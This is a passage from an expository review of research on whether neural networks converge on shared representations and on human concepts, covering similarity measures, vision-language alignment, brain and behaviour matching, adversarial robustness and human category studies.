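| sheep | 3 | 1 |
| car | 20 | 20 |
| van | 21 | 23 |
| tractor | 23 | 21 |

CKA is 0.97 because both networks put the animals far from the vehicles. But neighbour agreement with k = 1 is zero. The husky's closest neighbour is the wolf in network A and the sheep in network B, and the other five items' closest neighbours also differ between the networks. With k = 2, agreement is perfect because each item's two closest neighbours in both networks are the other two members of its group.

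### Photographs and captions

Huh and colleagues compared image and language models by measuring neighbour agreement, with k = 10, on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that agreed more with an image model also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic.

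However, the agreement reached only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. With k neighbours and n items, two unrelated networks would average k/(n − 1), which here is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The scores were therefore well above chance but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference that needs explaining.

Part of the gap probably comes from the captions. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example Huh and colleagues give. When they gave language models longer descriptions of the same images, agreement rose. They concede that networks with different information can't have the same representation, and that systems built for one narrow purpose, such as predicting the structure of proteins, may not converge with others.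 They point out that developers often try to imitate human abilities, and that the available hardware favours certain designs. Either could make networks more alike regardless of the structure of the world.

### Higher scores by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher scores even when they have nothing in common. One reason is width, which is how many numbers a network uses to represent each item. Suppose two networks each give every item d random numbers. Each number from the first network will be slightly correlated with each number from the second by chance. CKA squares these correlations, so they can't cancel out, and wider networks have more of them. For purely random numbers and n items, CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.2 if d is 256 and 0.8 if d is 4,096. The effect is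 smaller in real networks, whose numbers are correlated with one another, but it still raises the scores of wider networks. The chance level for neighbour agreement is k/(n − 1) at any width, where k is the number of neighbours compared for each item.

Deeper networks also have more chances to match by luck. Researchers usually don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks require 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks require 2,304.

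Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that the pairing with the images is random, and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles they find the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, and use it as the new zero:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ),

where s is the original score and any negative result counts as zero. If s is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, for example, the corrected score is only 0.17.

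Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, so ability accounted for about 20% of the variation in CKA instead of 74%. The correlation between neighbour agreement and ability stayed near 0.85. As language models became more capable, their representations increasingly matched those of image models in which items were neighbours, but not in how far away those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, named after Plato's student Aristotle, that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall layout.

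Landau and Keren worry that the apparent convergence may partly reflect random or spurious correlations, which become more numerous as networks grow. The shuffling test removes agreement that arises purely by chance, but not agreement that comes from quirks of the data that both networks learned. Shuffling the captions breaks those matches too, so they count as real.

### How local is local agreement?

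Ten neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024 images, so if it contains few other dogs, a husky's ten nearest neighbours may include almost any animal. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested much larger collections, comparing the image model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA. With ten neighbours (k = 10), agreement fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. With one (k = 1), it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

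An agreement of 0.008 is still far above chance, which at that scale is less than one in a million, but it means that fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matches. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection in the same way for pairs of image models or pairs of language models, agreement was still between 0.35 and 0.62.

When k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, was always set to 1% of the collection, agreement between the image model and the language model stayed about the same as the collection grew. At 15 million items, that means comparing 150,000 neighbours for each item. Both models seem to group cars together but arrange them differently within the group. The image model might place a photograph of a car closest to one of another car in the same pose, while the language model might place its caption closest to one that names the same make.

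Koepke and colleagues conclude that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found is coarse. In the example with six items, comparing two neighbours only tests whether the networks separate animals from vehicles. On this view, neighbour agreement among 1,024 items and CKA both reflect the same broad categories.

This explains the level of agreement better than the trend. If neighbour agreement and CKA both reflect the same categories, they should rise together as language models improve, but after the correction only neighbour agreement clearly does. The difference may be due to distances. If a network moves the vehicles further from the animals and spreads them out, CKA can change while every item keeps the same neighbours. So Koepke and colleagues could be right that the agreement is coarse, and Gröger and colleagues that it concerns neighbours and not distances.

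Missing detail in the captions explains some of the disagreement about fine distinctions, but probably not all of it. Koepke and colleagues gave language models descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into a thousand classes. Agreement between image and language models rose with the length of the descriptions, then levelled off at 100 to 250 words. It was then 83–92% as high as the agreement between two image models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as high when measured by how similarly the models ranked all the distances between items.

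They also found that within single classes, agreement between image and language models was 77–85% of the agreement between image models, a higher percentage than over the whole collection. If networks simply disagreed more about finer distinctions, we would expect a lower percentage within classes. But the comparison isn't straightforward, because each percentage also depends on how well the image models agree with each other in that case.

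### Does the trend continue?

The strongest language model in the 2024 comparison was Llama-3-70B. Koepke and colleagues repeated the experiment with 55 language models, including much newer ones. The newer models scored higher than the older ones on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, but their agreement with DINOv2 levelled off. The old trend line predicted that agreement less accurately than guessing the newer models' average would have. The same was true of newer models trained only to predict text, so later training to follow instructions or to reason can't be the whole explanation.

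When Koepke and colleagues measured ability by text prediction or by everyday common sense, the trend partly continued. Text prediction is the more relevant measure for the hypothesis that better prediction leads to convergence, because it is close to what the training loss measures. A model could get better at logic puzzles without learning anything new about which things appear together in photographs. However, recent models score so close to the maximum on the text prediction and common sense measures that they leave little room to test the trend.

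Koepke and colleagues kept the image model fixed, so its limits might have kept its agreement with the language models low. They found the same levelling off with all four sizes of DINOv2, which makes that explanation less likely, but they didn't test what happens when image and language models improve together.

Finally, Koepke and colleagues object to pairing each image with a single caption, since many captions can fit the same image and many images can fit the same caption. In a dataset with several computer-generated captions for each image, they found that agreement fell as they added captions. With more captions, a caption's nearest neighbour may be another caption for the same image, while the image's nearest neighbour has to be a different image. They accept that the fall comes from this flaw in the measure and doesn't show that the networks disagree.

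### Grouping without distances

Neighbour agreement compares small groups of items and ignores distances, while CKA compares the whole collection and depends on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. The measure joins all the items into a tree for each network, using the set of links with the smallest total length, and then counts the links that the two networks' trees share. After the shuffling correction, this score also tended to rise with model size, and it was above chance for all 204 pairs.

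You and colleagues then gave a shared link less weight if the networks disagreed about its length. If one network puts two items 10% further apart than the other does, after allowing for differences in overall scale, the link counts for 0.91 on the most lenient setting, 0.39 on the next and almost nothing on the third. On these three settings, agreement over the whole collection fell to 83%, 35% and 6% of its original level, and agreement between neighbours fell by similar amounts. Agreement also rose less with model size. Networks seem to agree much more about which items go together than about how far apart they are.

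It is less clear that the networks agree about the whole collection as well as about neighbours. The shortest tree connecting all the items always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This overlap explains some of the 0.97 correlation between the two scores across the 204 pairs. The study by You and colleagues also used the same 1,024 images and captions, so its result can't show whether the shared grouping extends to fine distinctions.

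### Shared attributes

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why networks might share neighbours but not distances. They suppose that each item has a short list of attributes and that a network represents the item by adding up one direction per attribute. A husky might be "dog" plus "furry" plus "four-legged". Different networks would give an item the same attributes but use different directions and weights for them.

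If the directions for different attributes are nearly perpendicular, the similarity of two items depends mostly on the attributes they share. Suppose a husky and a wolf share three attributes, a husky and a lizard share one, and every weight lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Each shared attribute adds between 0.64 and 1.44 to the dot product, so the husky's similarity is at least 1.92 to the wolf and at most 1.44 to the lizard. The husky is more similar to the wolf than to the lizard in every such network, but the size of the difference depends on the network.

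To test this, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that re-express a representation as a combination of a few features from a long list. Features extracted from image models and language models often matched each other more closely than the original representations did. This makes convergence on concepts more plausible, because a feature that applies to many items is closer to a concept than a set of neighbours is. But the features may not correspond to attributes that people would recognise, and the theory assumes that each item has a true list of attributes.

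Bangachev and colleagues also found that text models agreed more about common words than about rare ones. The pattern suggested an error proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, so a word a hundred times rarer would have ten times the error. Models learn rare distinctions late, and the concepts that people lack may mostly be rare distinctions. More data should reduce the disagreement if it is just noise, but might not if networks organise rare cases differently. We can't tell which is true from a low agreement score alone.

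### Learning to predict the same world

Most of these comparisons used networks that process single images or pieces of text. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether prediction makes networks agree. They trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, including a maze, a rope and a task of pushing an object. The predictors all had the same design, but each took its input from a different image model. These image models had learned from pictures in different ways and stayed fixed while the predictors trained.

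In most of the environments, predictors that took their input from the image models SigLIP and MAE became more similar to a reference predictor as training went on. This similarity didn't come only from the image models. After one round of training, the predictors usually agreed with each other less than the image models did, and their agreement often rose again by the tenth round. This is some of the best evidence that predicting the same events can make internal representations more alike.

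A predictor that received its input from ResNet, an image model of an older design, stayed different from the others throughout. Li and colleagues attribute this to ResNet's design. But that predictor also did worst at planning in four of the five environments, so it may have been different because it was weak.

Similar representations didn't guarantee similar performance either. Predictors based on three larger versions of DINOv2 were the most similar to the reference, which used the smallest version. Yet they solved the maze only 72–74% of the time, while the reference solved it every time. The predictor based on SigLIP also solved it every time, although its representation was less similar to the reference's.

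### Translating between text models

Networks that handle the same kind of data can represent it similarly enough for researchers to translate between them without matched examples. Search engines and similar programs use embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. The lists from two such models usually have nothing obvious in common. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator on a million lists from one model and a million from another, with no text appearing in both sets. This is like aligning two unlabelled maps of the same coast by the shape of the coastline.

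The translator converts each list into a shared form and then into the other model's format. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated lists from real ones, and the translator improves until that becomes difficult. A list translated into the other format and back must also roughly match the original, and lists that were similar before translation must still be similar.

For new texts from the same collection, the translated list was closer to the correct one than to any of 8,191 alternatives in 82–100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. This is good evidence that text models agree on more than which broad category a text belongs to. But the models weren't very independent, since all of them had learned to represent text, and both training sets came from one collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers.

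The translator did much worse on hospital records for many pairs of models. For one pair, it found the right match for 84% of texts from the original collection but only 1% of the hospital records. Yet the average cosine similarity between the translated and correct lists (which is 1 when they point in the same direction) was almost the same, at 0.83 for the original collection and 0.82 for the records. Translation still put the records in roughly the right region, but not precisely enough to tell one patient's record from another's. As with photographs and captions, two models can have a high similarity score and still differ on fine distinctions.

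### Agreement with each other and with people

Two networks can match on one measure and still differ internally. Kumar and colleagues trained networks to copy a picture of a skull, and these networks matched the evolved network's output but lacked its orderly structure. They had learned what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured, entangled representation. Comparing only the finished pictures would not have revealed this difference. Comparing neighbours has a similar limitation, because two networks could put a husky next to a wolf for different reasons, or use that similarity differently in later layers.

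Agreement between networks also doesn't show that they agree with people. If foragers use one name for a poisonous mushroom and a harmless one, two networks that both distinguish the mushrooms agree with each other but not with the foragers. Capable models could converge on a shared set of concepts that moves steadily further from ours. The two hypotheses about human concepts would therefore have to be tested against human judgements. Of the experiments described here, only the one on colours compared networks with human perception.

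Where neural networks agree with people, it may be because they learned from people. Koepke and colleagues say they would expect overlapping internet data to produce broad agreement about categories. For example, if two language models both have the concept of a weed, they probably both learned it from gardeners. Models of molecules and materials may give more independent evidence, since their data depends less on everyday human interests.

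## Do better vision models see more as people do?

Photographs are a good test of whether networks agree with people, because researchers can show the same picture to a person, a monkey and a network. They can then compare which objects each treats as similar, which parts of the picture matter, how neurons respond and what mistakes each makes. Most of the networks in these studies learned from labels or captions that people wrote, so human concepts were already part of what counted as correct. Accuracy on ImageNet, for example, measures how often a network agrees with the labels people gave the photographs.

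### Finding the odd one out

When people rate how alike two objects are, one person's 4 may be another's 6. Psychologists avoid this problem by showing three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. If someone shown a cat, a dog and a candelabra picks the candelabra, they judge the cat and the dog to be the most similar pair. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million such answers, which the psychologist Martin Hebart and colleagues had collected from 5,301 people using pictures of 1,854 kinds of object.

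To turn such answers into a map of human similarity, researchers give every object a list of numbers and adjust the lists until they predict the answers. The similarity S of two objects is the dot product of their lists. The predicted probability that people will pair a with b and leave out c is

exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)].

If S is 2 for the cat and the dog, and 0 for both pairs that include the candelabra, people should leave out the candelabra with probability 7.39/9.39, or 0.79. A method called VICE fits lists in which most numbers are close to zero. It describes the objects with 45 dimensions, many of which have an obvious meaning, such as food or animals.

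Researchers find a network's answer by comparing its representations of the three photographs. The two closest form the pair, and the third is the odd one out. The network's score is how often its answer matches a person's choice. Guessing would score 33%, and no method can score 100%, because people disagree about cases like a knife, a table and a candelabra. Hebart and colleagues estimated from repeated answers to the same questions that a perfect predictor would score 67%, compared with 64% for VICE.

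### Larger networks were no closer to people

Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no relationship between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and its odd-one-out score. The correlation was 0.10, so accuracy accounted for about 1% of the variation. The number of weights made no difference. Networks with the same training objective scored about the same, even when their designs differed and some were much more accurate than others. Changing the objective while keeping the design fixed changed the scores substantially. Larger and more varied training data also raised scores, especially photographs with captions.

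Much of the disagreement between networks and people was about how much weight to give each distinction. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a matrix that reweighted each network's representation to match human answers about some of the objects, then tested it on the others. After this adjustment, the networks trained on captions or on a very large labelled collection scored 60–61.5%, about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. The same adjustment improved agreement with people in two other experiments, where people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

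The networks represented food and animals well but did worse on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty. The caption-trained networks all scored about the same, even though they had learned from between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more images would close the gap. The comparison with VICE slightly exaggerates that gap, because VICE had learned from human answers about the same objects, while the networks were tested on new ones.

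Overall, the networks' accuracy made hardly any difference to their scores. This doesn't fit either hypothesis well, because more accurate networks should have scored higher if better predictors converged on human concepts, or lower if they moved away from them.

### Right answers for other reasons

Two systems can give a photograph the same label but rely on different parts of it. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared networks with people and monkeys in three ways. In each comparison, the match improved as networks became more accurate, up to a point, and then worsened.

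Two of the comparisons used recordings from monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. Researchers fit a linear formula that predicts the neurons' responses from a network's internal numbers, then test it on pictures they didn't use for fitting. On a public leaderboard called Brain-Score, these predictions improved as networks approached 70% accuracy on ImageNet. At that accuracy, the best predictions explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Among more accurate networks, the best predictions were worse.

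Anyone can submit a network to the leaderboard, often without saying how they trained it. Linsley and colleagues therefore tested hundreds of networks from a standard library on another set of recordings. Of these, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people, and four were more accurate. The trend reversed again, this time at the network TResNet. EVA-02, a 2023 network more accurate than people, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

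Linsley and colleagues used an online game in which players highlight the parts of a photograph that help identify the object. They compared the resulting maps with maps of how strongly each pixel affected a network's decision. The best match, a network trained to resist deliberately misleading images, captured about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people less well and relied more on features such as background textures and watermarks.

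The pressure to predict labels can explain this. If most photographs of a certain fish show it in an angler's hands, fingers help to predict the label, even though nobody thinks of fingers as part of the fish. A network that uses them has learned something true about the photographs, but the pattern comes from how people take and collect pictures. So a network can get better at predicting ImageNet labels and see less as people do, without getting any closer to the structure of the world.

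The cause of the reversal is unclear. Among the less accurate networks, those with more training data tended to match the neurons better, but Linsley and colleagues found no feature of design or training that explained the differences among the more accurate ones. They could partly undo the divergence by also training networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, and this improved the match with the neurons too.

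Networks in a library differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of scale. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided this by training more than 600 networks themselves, with different sizes and amounts of data. They compared the networks with recordings from four visual areas of the monkey brain, and with primates' own mistakes about which object a picture showed. Where C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, the scores roughly followed

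match with the brain = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

match with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06).

The best possible score is 1. The match with the brain levels off at 0.48, but the match with behaviour keeps improving slowly. Halving the remaining gap in behaviour takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times as much computation.

In this more controlled experiment, the match with the brain stopped improving but didn't get worse. The difference may be due to data, since Gokce and Schrimpf trained mainly on two collections of over a million images each, while some of the networks in the library learned from internet-scale data. Both papers report that networks' mistakes tend to become more like ours as they improve. So the evidence of divergence is more about how networks recognise objects than which objects they confuse.

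### Teaching networks that a starfish isn't like a cat

Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people say the starfish is the odd one out. Most vision networks pick the cat, apparently because of superficial features such as texture and background colour. Lampinen and Greff (2025) use this example in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* to introduce a study that Google DeepMind researchers and colleagues published in *Nature*.

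In that study, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, wrote new odd-one-out questions to find out which human distinctions networks miss. Some required people to compare very different kinds of thing, some concerned small differences within a category, and some tested whether people noticed a category boundary. This table shows how often the networks chose the same picture as the majority of people, before and after retraining to match human judgements:

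| Question about | Networks before | Networks after | One person and the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The original networks were good at detecting category boundaries, but some did little better than chance on broad categories. One classifier represented lizards as close to plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background. Its training did little to prevent this, because a classifier's loss depends on whether it can tell a lizard from a leaf. Once it can, putting the lizard closer to a dog than to the leaf doesn't reduce the loss further.

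The researchers retrained the networks in three steps because they had human answers about only a few thousand images, and large networks trained directly on so few would memorise them and lose other skills. First, they took one strong network, kept its weights fixed, and fitted a linear transformation to the human answers, including how uncertain people were. They then used this "teacher" network to answer millions of odd-one-out questions about a million new photographs. Finally, they trained other networks to match the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for changing their original weights too much.

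After retraining, the networks agreed with the majority about broad categories more often than individual people did. This is possible because individuals sometimes disagree with the majority, while a network can learn the most common view. The networks were also more uncertain about questions that people took longer to answer. On broad categories, the correlation between uncertainty and human response time was between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining and about 0.5 afterward.

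The retrained networks were better at other tasks too. When they learned a new category from a single labelled example, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. One network's accuracy at recognising pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. The retrained networks were also more accurate when the test photographs came from different subgroups of a category than the training photographs. On a set of natural photographs chosen because they fool networks, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

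Training these networks to share human concepts improved them. It should have made them worse if human concepts were a handicap that better models outgrow, so the result is evidence against a simple push away from human concepts. The networks' original training had not taught them some human distinctions that turned out to be useful.

But all these tests used human labels as the ground truth, which gives human-like categories an advantage. Classing a lizard as an animal helps a network label it "reptile", but might not help it predict how light scatters off the lizard's skin. The networks were also trained to imitate a strong teacher model, and some of their improvement may have come from what the teacher had learned before it was trained on any human answers. Where a retrained network and an unaligned baseline chose different pictures, every participant agreed more often with the retrained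 one. This shows that retraining made the network more human-like, but it doesn't show how much human judgements contributed to its other gains.

A preprint of the paper also notes that perfect agreement with people may not be desirable, since people contradict themselves and may differ between cultures. People's sense of similarity can depend on context, which these networks didn't account for. Someone packing for a picnic might group a knife with an apple, while someone sorting a toolbox would group it with a saw.

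### Networks that predict pictures

Image generators are a more direct test of whether prediction leads to human concepts, because they learn to predict pictures instead of labels. In a common form of training, a program adds noise to a picture and the network predicts the noise. The network's error is usually lower for pictures that fit the patterns it has learned. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) used this error to test whether 25 image and video generators matched people's judgments of which pictures look unnatural.

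The error on a single picture isn't very informative, because it depends heavily on how complicated the picture is. Removing a shadow can even lower the error while making the scene look wrong. Fukiage therefore compared pairs of pictures with nearly the same content and calculated

error on the altered picture − error on the original.

He compared this difference with how much less natural people found the altered picture.

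One set of pairs used the Thatcher illusion. If we turn the eyes and mouth of a face upside down, the face looks grotesque, but the change is much harder to see when the whole face is upside down. The generators showed the same pattern. People's average response to the change, in units of the standard deviation across all pairs, was 2.73 for upright faces and 1.09 for inverted ones. The five generators that best matched people averaged around 2.44 and 0.91. Across individual pairs, the typical generator's correlation with people was 0.75, and the highest was 0.84.

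The other pairs showed computer-made scenes with inconsistent shadows, reflections or lighting. For these pairs, the typical correlation was only 0.33, although the best generator reached 0.64. Generators and people both reacted strongly when a teapot's shadow pointed the wrong way, and both reacted little to the same change for an object with a less distinctive outline. But people strongly disliked reflections of a slightly wrong colour, which had little effect on the generators.

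Fukiage also tested 12 encoders, which are networks that represent pictures but don't generate them. The best generators matched people more closely than the best encoders, with a median correlation of 0.82 against 0.66 for faces and 0.60 against 0.49 for lighting. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an encoder's score was the distance between its representations of the two pictures, which measures how much a picture has changed but not whether the change made it look less natural.

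Larger generators generally matched people better over each set of pairs as a whole, which supports convergence. They were also more sensitive to altered reflections, however, without matching people's ratings of them any better. We'd expect this if better predictors detect physical errors that people overlook, but the larger generators might also have responded to details unrelated to physics. The study also can't fully separate learning about the world from learning about people's preferences, because people select the pictures that generators learn from.

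### Shared labels, different boundaries

Ordinary photographs often can't show whether a network relies on shape or texture, because both usually indicate the same object. In 2019 the vision researcher Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated the two with pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to answer "elephant", while people went by the shape. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite later studies in which larger datasets or altered training pictures reduced this reliance on texture. At least part of this difference between networks and people therefore seems to come from limited training data.

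Adversarial images reveal a difference that is harder to remove. These are pictures that someone has altered slightly, usually too little for people to notice, to make a network give the wrong answer. A common rule lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Many small changes can have a large combined effect. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values. Suppose a simple classifier adds up these values, each multiplied by +1 or −1, and answers "cat" if the total is high enough. An attacker who shifts every value by 8 in the direction that lowers the total can reduce it by 24,576. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel out, and the total typically changes by only about 443 (8 × √3,072). The deliberate attack has about 55 times the effect of random noise of the same size. Real networks are more complicated, but this helps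 explain how a classifier can cope with noise and still be easy to fool.

Training on ordinary photographs does little to fix this weakness, because the harmful combinations of changes almost never occur in them by chance. A network can agree with people about nearly every photograph anyone will take and still draw the boundary of "cat" in a different place. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) stresses this difference between agreeing in most cases and agreeing in all of them.

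Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to bring the boundaries between classifiers' categories closer to ours by training classifiers on several copies of each picture at once, at different resolutions and with random noise and small shifts. People also see objects at varying levels of sharpness, because their eyes move and only the centre of their vision is sharp. The classifier combined predictions from several of its layers so that one very confident layer couldn't decide the answer alone. They reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs, against a standard set of attacks.

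These results overstated how well the classifier could resist attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) originally reported accuracy close to zero, but its attack contained a bug. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that each round of changes started from the already altered picture, so the total change could reach 20 times the allowed limit. After fixing the bug, Zhang and colleagues still cut the accuracy of the publicly released version from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Fort reported preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version.

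Some of the remaining mistakes make sense to people. Fort altered a picture of a house until his classifier labelled it "road", and a picture of the sea until the classifier labelled it "mountain". When he showed both pictures at a lecture, the audience chose from a short list of labels and mostly picked the same wrong ones. This was an informal demonstration with two pictures, and the short list may have made agreement more likely. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their successful attacks made visible, meaningful changes, such as turning a cat into something like a dog, but others didn't.

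If people also see a road in the altered picture, the picture may have become ambiguous, and the classifier's answer is not evidence that its concept of a road differs from ours. But if only the classifier changes its answer, its category includes pictures that people would leave out. The category is alien in that sense, even though it has the same name as the human one and matches it on almost every ordinary photograph.

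The difference matters when a program searches for whatever the classifier scores most highly. Starting from a blank image and raising an ordinary classifier's score for "cat" usually produces something that looks like noise, while doing the same with the multi-resolution classifier produces recognisable features of a cat. Yet in tests by Zhang and colleagues, small changes to real photographs could still make that type of classifier mislabel about nine in ten pictures in CIFAR-10. A recognisable picture of a cat therefore shows that the classifier has learned some of the features people associate with cats, but not that it draws the boundary between cats and other things where people do.

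## Do better language models organise concepts more as people do?

Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, so even a category with no basis in botany, such as "weed", helps them do it. If a language model sorts things as people do, it may have learned this from the structure of the world or only from the structure of the text.

Text may also make people's concepts look more alike than they are. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes language as a very lossy compression of what people see. The word "car" works because speaker and listener already have similar ideas of cars, and it leaves out how the cars they imagine differ. A model that learns from text therefore learns mostly from what people's ideas have in common.

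Because of this confound, agreement with people is weak evidence that the world favours human concepts. Growing disagreement would be stronger evidence of divergence, because the training data push models towards agreement. But the disagreement has to be about concepts, since a model can also differ from people just because it knows more.

### Which things are alike?

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 openly available models on questions such as whether a lion is more similar to a mouse or to a tank. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 everyday objects. The researchers used the answers to build a 30-dimensional map for each model, in which objects that the model often chose as similar lie close together. They then rotated, shifted and scaled each map to fit as closely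 as possible to a human map, built from 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people.

A model's score, R², is the share of the variation in the human map that the model's map explains. Scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.49. Larger models tended to score higher (the correlation with the number of weights was 0.45), and so did models trained on more text (0.33). By contrast, size made no difference among the image classifiers that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested. The researchers found similar patterns when they repeated the test with 213 words for emotions.

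However, when Studdiford and colleagues analysed all the models' features together, neither size nor the amount of training text made a significant difference of its own. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, in which developers train a model further on examples of requests and good responses. The width of the models' internal representations also mattered.

Instruction tuning might improve a model's answers without changing its concepts. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.10 to 0.46 with tuning. A model that has learned only to continue text may answer many of the questions unreliably, which would produce a poor map even if its representations are good. The scores also correlated at 0.68 with a separate test of how well models follow instructions. Using answers instead of internal numbers let people and models take similar tests, but it makes it hard to tell whether a higher score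 reflects different concepts or only better answers.

Two comparisons suggest that a model doesn't need much ability to organise concepts much as people do. FastText, an older program that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, matched the human map notably well, although it is far smaller than any of the language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the map less well than some open models that did much worse on standard tests of ability. It seems that a model can learn a good deal of this similarity from which words occur together, and that greater ability doesn't necessarily increase it.

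We can't tell from these scores how far the best models are from an ordinary person. The human map pools thousands of people's choices, so one person's map wouldn't match it perfectly either.

### Hundreds of psychology experiments

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, made a much broader comparison and did measure how well people agree with one another. They converted 258 experiments from 100 published papers into a common format and gave them to 50 language models. The experiments cover everyday reasoning, such as guessing what someone wants, deciding who is to blame for an accident or predicting where a falling object will land. The researchers asked each model every question ten times and compared its average answers with people's averages.

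For the human ceiling, they split the participants into two halves at random and measured how well one half's averages predicted the other's, with a correction for the smaller groups. The table shows the results as R², the share of variation that two sets of averages have in common:

| Material | Best model | One half of the people and the other |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
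| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Among the open models, fit to human judgements correlated strongly with size (0.81 with the logarithm of the number of weights, for both text and video). Once Wu and colleagues allowed for size, newer models were no better on text or images, but slightly better on video. Fit to human judgements also improved much more slowly than scores on tests of mathematics, programming and science over the same two years.

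Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people least well on physical reasoning, with an average R² of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. We'd expect this if agreement came mainly from text, since people rarely write down exactly how a tower of blocks will fall. But the physical experiments in the collection also tend to have more complex, continuous scenes than the others, so we can't tell from this result whether the model has unfamiliar concepts of physics or is just bad at seeing what happens in a video.

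Wu and colleagues checked several simpler explanations for the gap. They repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants, whose average answers matched the original human averages much better than Gemini's did (0.84 against 0.62). Gemini recognised the source paper from the materials in about one case in six, but its answers didn't match people's significantly better when it recognised the paper more accurately.

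The researchers also considered whether models differ from people because they reason better. Only 11 of the experiments reported how often people were right. On those, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, which isn't a significant difference. Gemini also matched people more closely in experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. This counts against the idea that the present gap comes from superhuman ability. It can't show what happens above human level, because the researchers chose experiments in which people already do nearly as well as possible.

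CogGym compares answers, so it is only indirect evidence about concepts. A model can share someone's concept of blame and still give a careless driver a different blame rating.

### Robins, penguins and compression

A more direct test is to examine how models internally arrange the members of a category. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people consider some members better examples than others. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with ratings from her experiments and a similar one. The ratings covered 1,049 items in 34 categories.

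The researchers used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort the items by each model's internal numbers for them, into as many groups as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human categories, the models' best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, two even older sets of word vectors, did about as well as recent models.

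The researchers also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through its training. Its agreement with human categories rose from almost zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then rose more slowly. These results don't suggest that the model first learned human categories and later lost them.

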